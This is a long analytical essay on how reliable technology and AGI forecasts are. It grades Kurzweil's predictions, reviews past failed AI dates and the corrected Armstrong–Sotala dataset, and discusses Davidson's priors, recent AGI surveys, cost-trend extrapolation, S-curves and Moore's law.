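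People can grade the same predictions very differently if they apply different rules. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He accepted anything that had happened by the end of 2011, which allowed for two years of delay, and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. Another reader graded the same ten but required every part of a prediction to be basically right, and gave Kurzweil a score of 10% to 20%. Armstrong found only half of his sample at least partly true even with the two-year allowance, which suggests that a year or two of lateness explains little of the gap between the score Kurzweil gave himself and the scores other people gave him.

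None of the judges worked blind, so their opinions of Kurzweil may have affected their ratings. Kurzweil also had a stake in some of the outcomes. For at least eight of the predictions he graded correct, he cites products or studies from companies he had founded, such as a handheld device that reads print aloud to blind people. He says he uses his forecasts mainly to time his own projects, so a product from his own company is partly evidence that he carried out a plan. Some of the volunteers may not have known which products already existed. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested showing them Kurzweil's defences to see how many would change their ratings, which would be a good way to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about words.

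A percentage also means little without a baseline. Armstrong wrote that even 30% is much better than chance, but when readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could calculate one. Luu's review gives other forecasters' scores as 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, 10% for the futurist Patrick Dixon and 50% for the programmer Steve Yegge. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, largely by betting against other people's unlikely predictions. Forecasters can therefore raise their percentage by being cautious, but Kurzweil's predictions were not cautious.

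Rennie tries to correct for easy predictions by objecting to those that were unoriginal. In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. But he also quotes a 1987 article that said the same vision had "proved illusory" in the United States. Predicting that the idea would succeed was therefore riskier than Rennie allows, even though Kurzweil did not invent it.

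### Did the computing trend hold while the applications failed?

People who defend Kurzweil's record often say he was right about the trend and wrong about some of the gadgets. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that his most important predictions were perhaps those implied by his exponential graphs. He said computing power per dollar had followed a "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential" path for 110 years. These claims are a reason to assess his predictions about computing separately from those about its uses.

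| What the prediction tests | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and power of computing | A $1,000 personal computer does about a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | Roughly right, using the peak speed of graphics cards |
| Price and power of computing | A supercomputer does 20 million billion calculations per second | 2009 | Late: IBM planned to start one in 2012 |
| Price and power of computing | A computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money reaches the same speed | 2019 | Wrong by a wide margin |
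| Devices | People mainly use portable computers | 2009 | Right: world laptop sales passed desktop sales in 2008 |
| Devices | Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images shown through displays at the eyes | 2019 | Wrong: every volunteer who rated it said so |
| Language and speech | People create most text by speaking | 2009 | Wrong, as Kurzweil conceded in one of his two gradings |
| Language and speech | Translating telephones are in common use | 2009 | Late: apps appeared in 2009 and became practical for ordinary conversation in the late 2010s |
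| Medicine | Remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | 2011 | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology | Researchers have demonstrated self-controlling machines built atom by atom | 2009 | At best partly right: Kurzweil cites progress on key elements |
| Nanotechnology | Carbon nanotubes are a common material for computer circuits | 2019 | Wrong: silicon still dominated in 2020 |

The computing predictions were fairly accurate at first. In 2009, a buyer could build a $1,000 computer around a graphics card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second, although ordinary programs could rarely use all of it. The supercomputer prediction was a few years too early. By Kurzweil's own account, the machine IBM was planning would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one running in late 2010.

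Ten years later, the price prediction had failed badly. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares it with an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion calculations per second, less than a thousandth of the predicted speed. This comparison is too harsh, because the computer was not an especially cheap source of calculations, and Kurzweil's success in 2009 had depended on graphics cards. But *Halfway to the Singularity* reaches a similar conclusion using Kurzweil's own data. His 2005 forecast was that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, but the best value in his records was about a hundred times lower.

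If $1,000 bought about 10^12 calculations per second in 2009 and 10^14 in 2023, the computing power it bought doubled about every 2.1 years. To reach the predicted 10^16, it would have had to double about once a year. The estimate is crude because the two figures come from different kinds of chip, but it makes it unlikely that the growth rate was increasing. Luu says that the unusually fast growth around 2000 came partly from companies racing to beat an industry schedule, and that chip engineers thought it could not last.

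The applications had a more mixed record. Virtual reality did worst. Five of the 105 statements about 2019 received only "false" ratings, and all five concerned simulated presence or touch. Medicine and nanotechnology also fell far behind his predictions. Language and speech software eventually did much better. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that speech recognition, live captions and translation in ordinary conversation had become real only in the previous few years, and argued that nobody could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from the performance of the methods then in use. Kurzweil had also correctly predicted that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connections between brain cells, would be in wide use by 2019.

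So the usual defence gets the later part of the record partly backwards. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially but fell far short of Kurzweil's forecast, while some of his most doubtful software predictions came true anyway. This supports his intuition about software more than his method, because the software arrived without the cheap computing that he thought would bring it.

### Do late successes support steady acceleration?

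Kurzweil thinks he deserves most of the credit when a prediction comes true a few years late. He says his critics claimed he was wrong by decades or centuries, not just a few years. In his film about the singularity, a machine fails a test of human-level conversation in 2029 and passes it in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future would then have been right. His would clearly be right compared with that of someone who thought machines would never pass. Someone who doubted only his timetable would have a better claim, because the timetable is wrong in the film.

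Predictions that came true late fit some versions of accelerating progress better than others. If Kurzweil had the rate of growth right but overestimated how advanced technology was in 1999, his predictions should come true a roughly constant number of years late, or fewer and fewer years late if the growth rate is rising. If he overestimated the rate of growth, the delays should get longer the further ahead he looked. For example, if progress took twice as long as he expected, a ten-year prediction would come true ten years late and a twenty-year prediction twenty years late.

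The record so far looks more like an error in the rate. The prediction for a $1,000 computer in 2009 was roughly right, but the much larger forecasts for 2019 and 2023 were far too high. The volunteers' scores also fell, from 42% for the ten-year predictions to 24% for the twenty-year ones. This drop is weaker evidence than the computing data, because different people did the rating and long-range forecasts are harder under any theory.

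*Halfway to the Singularity* reports, more favourably, that many of the 2009 predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, and attributes this finding to the second volunteer assessment. But the volunteers in 2020 rated only the predictions for 2019. The idea that the world Kurzweil predicted for 2009 had arrived by 2019 came from an online discussion. Rating the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039 would be more informative. If most are true by 2029, he was about ten years too early. If most become true only around 2039, technology took twice as long as he expected.

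Anyone running such a test would need to check why each prediction came true. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. This was false that year but became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. In a simple count, both predictions would be only a year late, although technological acceleration had little to do with either.

Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast did not come true, even late. In 2001, he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would not shrink with age. Luu found that the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, Kurzweil expected to reach the same point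 in 2029, which was thirteen years away, compared with ten in his 2001 forecast.

### The dates that have not changed

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his two most important predictions, that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity will arrive by 2045. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his test for 2029 is whether a machine can pass as human in conversation, under detailed rules he set out in 2002 for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. For 2045, he expects devices with millions of connections to the brain to merge human minds with AI.

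Kurzweil has kept these dates, so he can't be accused of pushing the singularity back each time it fails to arrive, and readers will be able to grade a forecast he made decades in advance. But his consistency doesn't show that the dates are right. Neither had passed by 2026, and a forecaster who never changes a date may be ignoring new evidence. The evidence about computing prices did change, so Kurzweil needs to explain why he kept the same dates.

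Slower declines in the price of computing are a much more serious problem for Kurzweil's 2045 date than for his 2029 date. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which is also the speed of the supercomputer that IBM planned to start in 2012. By his reckoning, a laboratory could therefore have enough computing power for human-level AI even if the same power remained too expensive for a household. Slower price declines have little effect on the 2029 date, provided somebody is willing to pay for large machines.

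Kurzweil's 2045 date depended on the price of computing. In 2005, he calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and that the machines built each year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that $1,000 will buy at most 10^19 by 2045, and more likely 10^15 or 10^16. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every year from its 2023 level, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second until about 2063. Better software might make up the difference, since a more efficient program needs fewer calculations, but Kurzweil based the 2045 date on the quantity of computing, so he would need a new argument for it.

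The essay also notes that the 2024 book still emphasizes the falling price of computing but gives no numerical forecasts for it. Readers therefore have fewer ways than they had in 2005 to check whether Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is on track. He has already moved his longevity forecast, and now expects that, starting in the early 2030s, people will gain a year of life expectancy for every year they live.

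## Do past wrong dates for AGI discredit today's dates?

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is still three years away, but earlier researchers gave dates that passed long ago. Critics often cite these failures as a reason to dismiss the dates researchers give now.

In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website of failed forecasts, dates the remark to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face. But he meant a comparative advantage, in which people keep the jobs where machines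 outdo them by the least. He still wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do all the work.

I. J. Good changed his date for an ultraintelligent machine more than once. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from sixteen years to twenty-four. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

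Minsky may never have made the most extreme early prediction attributed to him. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and that other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. The archive still lists the prediction under Minsky's name.

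Famous quotations also misrepresent what most early researchers believed. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists took part in a poll about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, 17 chose twenty years or less, 20 chose fifty years, and 26 chose more than fifty. Those fifty years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right to expect a longer wait. Researchers also did not keep promising AGI decade after decade. Muehlhauser notes that the people who later compiled published predictions found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

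### What did Armstrong and Sotala find?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied these predictions as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median for a group of experts.

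The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were not good at predicting when AI would arrive, and reported that their answers were much the same as those of non-experts. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). One cynical explanation is that a date twenty years away is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their career.

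Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had also typically put AI about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala thought that newer predictions might therefore suffer from the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only predictions whose dates had come by 2012 could have failed, so the failed group could not include recent predictions with distant dates. Two forecasters can also put AI the same distance ahead when only one of them has a good reason for it.

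Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The law is named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law. A later analysis of the data by the research group AI Impacts, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, supports their conclusion. If the law were true, older people should predict shorter waits, but the analysis found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

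### What was wrong with the data?

The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had a column for predictions that rested on "expert authority", but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. "Expert authority" meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The number of predictions with that label, 62, was the same as the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others had predictions both with and without the label, because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not.

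Armstrong then found that 54% of AGI researchers, 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else had predicted AI in 10 to 25 years. So the cluster remained after the correction overall, but it was much stronger among AGI researchers than among other AI researchers. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the error but argued that the broader case against experts still held, because experts disagreed widely, many of their predictions had failed, and psychologists would expect poor judgement on a task with so little feedback.

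AI Impacts also corrected the sample, removing duplicates, survey averages and entries collected in a biased way, and adding some missing predictions. Of the 65 predictions in the corrected sample, Muehlhauser counts 46 from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by one blogger. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a narrow set.

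Armstrong's conversion rules may also have strengthened the cluster. AI Impacts notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but that his method could put them fifty years apart. Treating "within forty years" as a range would likewise turn it into a prediction of twenty years.

The cleaned data still give some support to the idea that AI always seems equally far away. Predictions from before and after 2000 put it about equally far in the future. But most predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they could hardly reveal a change over several decades. The six earliest were unusually optimistic, since all gave a wait shorter than the median of thirty years.

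### How much do seventy years of failure count?

Even without a reliable dataset of predictions, a critic can point out that researchers have tried to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and, after seventy years, have not clearly succeeded. The critic can then infer that they probably won't succeed soon.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, shows how to put a number on this argument. He starts from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let f be the chance that someone would have given to success in the first year, and n the number of failed years since. In the simplest version of Davidson's rule, the chance of success next year is

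1 / (1/f + n)

Each failure makes the denominator larger and the chance smaller. If f is 1/300, the chance of success next year after 70 failures is 1/370, or about 0.27%. To find the chance over several years, multiply together the chances of failing in each one and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, so the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

| Chance of success in the first year (f) | Chance within twenty years, judged in 1956 | Chance within the next twenty years, after 70 failures |
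|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 29% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Laplace's own rule uses 1/2, which would have made AGI 91% likely in the first ten years of research. Davidson considers that absurd for such an ambitious project. He prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

The table shows that seventy years of failure greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected quick success, but hardly change that of someone who always expected a long project. For someone who started at 1/300, the chance of AGI within twenty years falls only from about 6% to about 5%. A critic who puts that chance near 2% is therefore relying mainly on a belief that AGI was extremely difficult from the start, rather than on the decades of failure.

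The rule is a problem for advocates too. After seventy failures, it puts the chance of AGI in the next twenty years below about 22%, however optimistic the starting value. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than not within that time needs evidence that the rule leaves out.

Davidson notes that the rule leaves out some evidence, most obviously how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. The rule gives the same answer whether researchers made no progress in the last seventy years or solved nearly every part of the problem. When he wrote, he thought this omission made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far less capable than AGI. If later systems are much closer, it could make the estimates too low.

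The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. AI research used far more people and computers in 2020 than in 1960, so counting each year as one trial understates recent effort. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 was 4% if each calendar year counted equally, 8% if he measured effort by researchers' working time, and 15% if he used computing power. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low and rises over time because researchers may have completed more of the steps, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple rule's answer.

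### Which predictions get into the record?

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels its entries either "closed", meaning falsified, or "open". It has no label for predictions that came true, so readers can't use it to calculate how often AI forecasters are right. Entries can also be closed too early. Vinge's prediction is marked "closed" because his thirty-year window ended in 2023, although the latest date he considered likely was 2030.

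AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records successes as well as failures. By September 2026 it had graded five of its eleven forecasts as one hit (an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad) and four misses. Recording both is fairer, but eleven forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately chooses the "loudest" ones.

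Public predictions of AGI overrepresent optimists even before anyone compiles them into a list. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that the typical AGI researcher in the MIRI data was about two decades more optimistic than the typical AI researcher outside that field. People with a surprising view also have more reason to publish it. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates about ten years later on average. A record of public statements therefore makes researchers as a group look more overoptimistic than they were.

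Recent forecasts have also erred by predicting too little progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews eighteen months of forecasts and finds that most people expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His review covers steps toward AGI, so it can't show that anyone's date for AGI itself is right.

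### Is AGI still 15 to 25 years away?

Some current forecasts still fall in the old range, but others predict AGI much sooner. The largest survey is by AI Impacts, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, and Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the definition the institute used in spring 2026. A July 2026 copy of the question list on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate dates for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the newest poll, in which the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers.

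| Forecast | When people answered | What has to happen | Middle estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 18 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | 74 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 24 |
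| Metaculus, weaker form | July 2026 | An AI system meets the site's criteria for "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | 2 |
| Metaculus, stronger form | July 2026 | An AI system meets a harder set of criteria, which include robotics | October 2032 | 6 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | About 2029–2031 | 3–5 |

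The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after that. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

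None of these groups represents everyone who works on AI. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. The Cybernews poll is far smaller and used a looser definition of AGI, under which 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists. Just over half said reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

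The AI Impacts estimate of 18 years fits the old pattern of placing AGI about twenty years away, but the group's earlier estimates do not. Its middle estimate was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, whereas it would have stayed about the same if researchers always said "twenty years from now". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which an earlier group of experts gave an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050. The 2024 estimate falls within the same period, more than a decade later.

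A shrinking predicted wait for AGI does not prove that the forecasts are accurate. The survey's median estimate moved by twelve years between 2022 and 2023 alone, and the wording of the question affects the date even more. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, but the survey's dates for these two milestones are 56 years apart. The survey paper offers no firm explanation for such a large gap.

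*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND drafted largely by language models, reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence, but it probably does so only a little, because the people behind all three methods were watching the same AI systems improve. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no settled forecasts of AGI, so nobody can use them to check forecasters' calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

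A predicted date for AGI is harder to check when the prediction doesn't define AGI. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong. Benaich grades his old predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. He will have to decide what "AGI 2027" meant before he can grade it.

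AI Impacts' middle estimate is a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task within 18 years. Davidson's rule, which bases the chance on past failure, gives at most about 21% when each calendar year counts as a trial. Researchers can justify the higher figure only with evidence that AI is much closer to human level now than when Simon and Minsky made their predictions.

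## When can an exponential trend be projected forward?

Davidson's rule ignores how fast AI is improving, and advocates say that measured trends supply the missing evidence. Trends do so only if they are likely to continue. A trend deserves more trust if it has a long record, if people chose the measure before knowing how it would turn out, if they understand what causes the growth, and if earlier extrapolations of similar trends were roughly accurate.

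A long record matters because a few good years can look like a trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond compare three technologies for generating electricity. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three with no lasting trend. The cost of nuclear power generally rose, by a factor of two or three. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Nuclear and solar power were both new in the 1950s, and a few years of prices would not have shown which would become cheap. Expert judgement was not much help either, since for several decades forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

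Someone who searches through dozens of measures after the fact can find one that grew quickly. Choosing the measure in advance avoids that problem, but Sarma and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. For example, AI developers can raise a test score by training for the test, without improving general ability as much.

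Knowing what causes a trend helps people see when it might stop. One proposed cause of falling costs is experience. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If production stopped, Wright's law predicts that costs would stop falling, while a simple extrapolation over time predicts that they would keep falling forever. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one of these methods predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Knowing a likely cause has therefore done little to make forecasts more accurate, though forecasters can still watch for changes in that cause.

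### How far off are extrapolations of technology costs?

Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation by making forecasts from past dates. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. These ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology, they chose a past year, calculated the average rate of change in cost over the previous five years, and projected it up to twenty years ahead. They compared the projections with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

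Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks last. If a technology has a bad year, the model does not expect it to catch up with its old trend line later. The forecast error therefore grows with time, and in the basic version its variance is

variance = K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of the yearly noise (the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost), τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data. The first term, K²τ, comes from the new shocks, one for each year of the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the average rate. An estimate based on m years has a variance of K²/m, and a forecaster who gets the rate wrong repeats the mistake every year, so the error is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ².

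Suppose that computing power per dollar has doubled every year, with K = 0.3, and that a forecaster with ten years of data looks ten years ahead. The variance is 0.09 × (10 + 100/10) = 1.8, so the standard deviation is about 1.34. Because these are natural logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e^1.34, or about 3.8. The forecaster expects growth of 1,024 times, but anything from about 270 to 3,900 times would be unremarkable. A factor of 3.8 equals about two years of growth at this rate, so an event that requires 1,024 times as much computing power could easily come two years early or late, even if the underlying trend had not changed.

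| Years ahead | Typical error, 10 years of data | In time | Typical error, 40 years of data | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 2.3 | 1.2 years | factor of 2.0 | 1.0 year |
| 10 | factor of 3.8 | 1.9 years | factor of 2.9 | 1.5 years |
| 20 | factor of 10 | 3.4 years | factor of 5.2 | 2.4 years |
| 40 | factor of 70 | 6.1 years | factor of 15 | 3.9 years |

A noise level of 0.3 is realistic for computer hardware, since Farmer and Lafond's figures are 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard drives and 0.38 for memory chips. But the squared errors in their tests were about twice as large as the basic formula predicts, which they attribute to good and bad years tending to come in runs. With that correction, the typical error in the ten-year example is a factor of about 6.7, or 2.7 years.

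So a missed date does not show that a trend has failed, but the formula limits how large a miss an advocate can blame on noise. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast how much computing power $1,000 would buy in 2023, and he was about a hundred times too high. He claimed roughly a century of data, so m = 100, and with K = 0.3 the typical error over eighteen years is a factor of about 4, or 7 with the correction. A hundredfold error is much too large to be ordinary noise, and suggests that he had the growth rate wrong.

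The study has limits. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, but a past forecaster could not have known which ones would keep improving. The 13 they left out included crude oil and nuclear power. Their longer forecasts also tended to predict slightly too much progress, although they had little data beyond eleven years. Few of their records were long enough to test forecasts more than twenty years ahead, so they had much less evidence for horizons like the one in the last row of the table. They also studied costs, which can be measured in dollars, while measures of what AI systems can do, such as the length of task they can complete, have much shorter records.

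Some advocates accept that trends become less reliable the further they are projected. *Excerpts from The Spike* calls extending a current curve "nothing but guesswork and faith". Farmer and Lafond's results show that this is too pessimistic for costs over a decade or two. From 33 years of data in which solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year, they estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

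### An S-curve looks exponential at first

Farmer and Lafond's model has no ceiling, and many critics think that growth always meets one. The usual description of such growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

L(t) = A / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

Here A is the ceiling, M is the midpoint (the year when the quantity reaches half the ceiling and is adding the most per year), and W sets the pace. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the equation becomes approximately

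L(t) ≈ A · e^((t − M)/W)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69 × W. The S-curve falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower. Nobody will notice a gap of that size if costs vary by 30% a year.

Early data don't determine the height of the ceiling either. If A is ten times larger and the midpoint comes 3.3 doublings later, the early part of the curve stays the same. The same early data could therefore come from a technology that is about to slow down or from one that can still improve many times over.

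Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, has made the best-known case against the singularity from S-curves. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he argues that anything that grows under competition has natural limits or runs into diminishing returns. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they only disagree about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Both sides concede a lot by this, because the early data can't settle how long that will take.

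Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had called his figure notional, and he was right that there had to be a ceiling, since no more than 100% of people can be online, but he set it too low. Technology as a whole has no such obvious maximum, so critics who predict a ceiling need evidence for it just as much as advocates need evidence that exponential growth will continue.

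Some limits on a trend come from the measure rather than the technology. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across many subjects, the best AI systems rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. Human experts score about 90%. Progress on this test had to slow because the systems had few questions left to get right, regardless of how their abilities were changing.

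### Do the S-curves chain together?

Kurzweil's main answer to Modis is that successive S-curves add up to one exponential, but they do so only under particular conditions. If a new method arrives every twenty years and each raises the ceiling tenfold, growth averages tenfold every twenty years, which is exponential. If each new method instead adds the same amount as the last, long-run growth is only linear. If each still raises the ceiling tenfold but the waits between them get longer, growth is slower than exponential. A chain of S-curves is therefore compatible with almost any long-run pattern, so Kurzweil needs evidence about the size and timing of the next curves.

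Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to measure such a chain in AI. They added several logistic curves together and fitted the sum to the total number of notable AI systems built up to each year from 1950 to 2023. Their best fit has three waves:

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems the wave adds in total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
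| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

One study concluded that the current wave of AI was growing fastest around 2024 and would level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough. A count of AI research papers gave a similar date for the fastest growth. The study therefore judged a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

This conclusion is much less secure than the close fit suggests. Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, and the number of new systems could level off while each one became far more capable. Their data also end in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint of the third wave, when the ceiling is still hard to estimate. In addition, several very different curves can fit the same past data. A formula that researchers use to study financial bubbles explained 99.95% of the variation in the total, compared with 99.96% for the three waves.

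The results also look more favourable to Kurzweil than Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The waves form a chain of S-curves whose steps get bigger. The second wave is about four times as large as the first, and the third is about 26 times as large as the second, although the midpoints are a similar distance apart. The forecast levels off because it contains no fourth wave, but Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave ends. If they are right, their curve does not show when progress in AI will slow.

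### What happened to Moore's law?

Moore's law is a good test of these arguments because it has a long record and many forecasts of AI depend on it. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Smaller transistors also made chips faster, cheaper and more efficient, so people began to use "Moore's law" for other trends, such as a doubling of computing speed every eighteen months. In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data, the cost of a transistor halved about every seventeen months.

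These trends did not all slow down together. In the mid-2000s, clock speed (the number of steps a processor carries out per second) almost stopped rising because faster chips would have overheated, but the number of transistors kept growing. Projecting the earlier trend forward would have worked well for transistor numbers but would soon have been badly wrong for clock speed. Whether Moore's law held therefore depends on which measure a forecaster had chosen beforehand.

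Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip so that it could do many calculations at once. AI developers turned to graphics processors, which suit AI because its calculations divide easily into parts that can run at the same time. This supports Kurzweil's claim that people find another way forward when one method slows. It fits the details of his forecast less well, because he had named three-dimensional circuits as the next method. He also expected growth to speed up, but from 2009 to 2023 the computing power that $1,000 bought doubled only about every 2.1 years.

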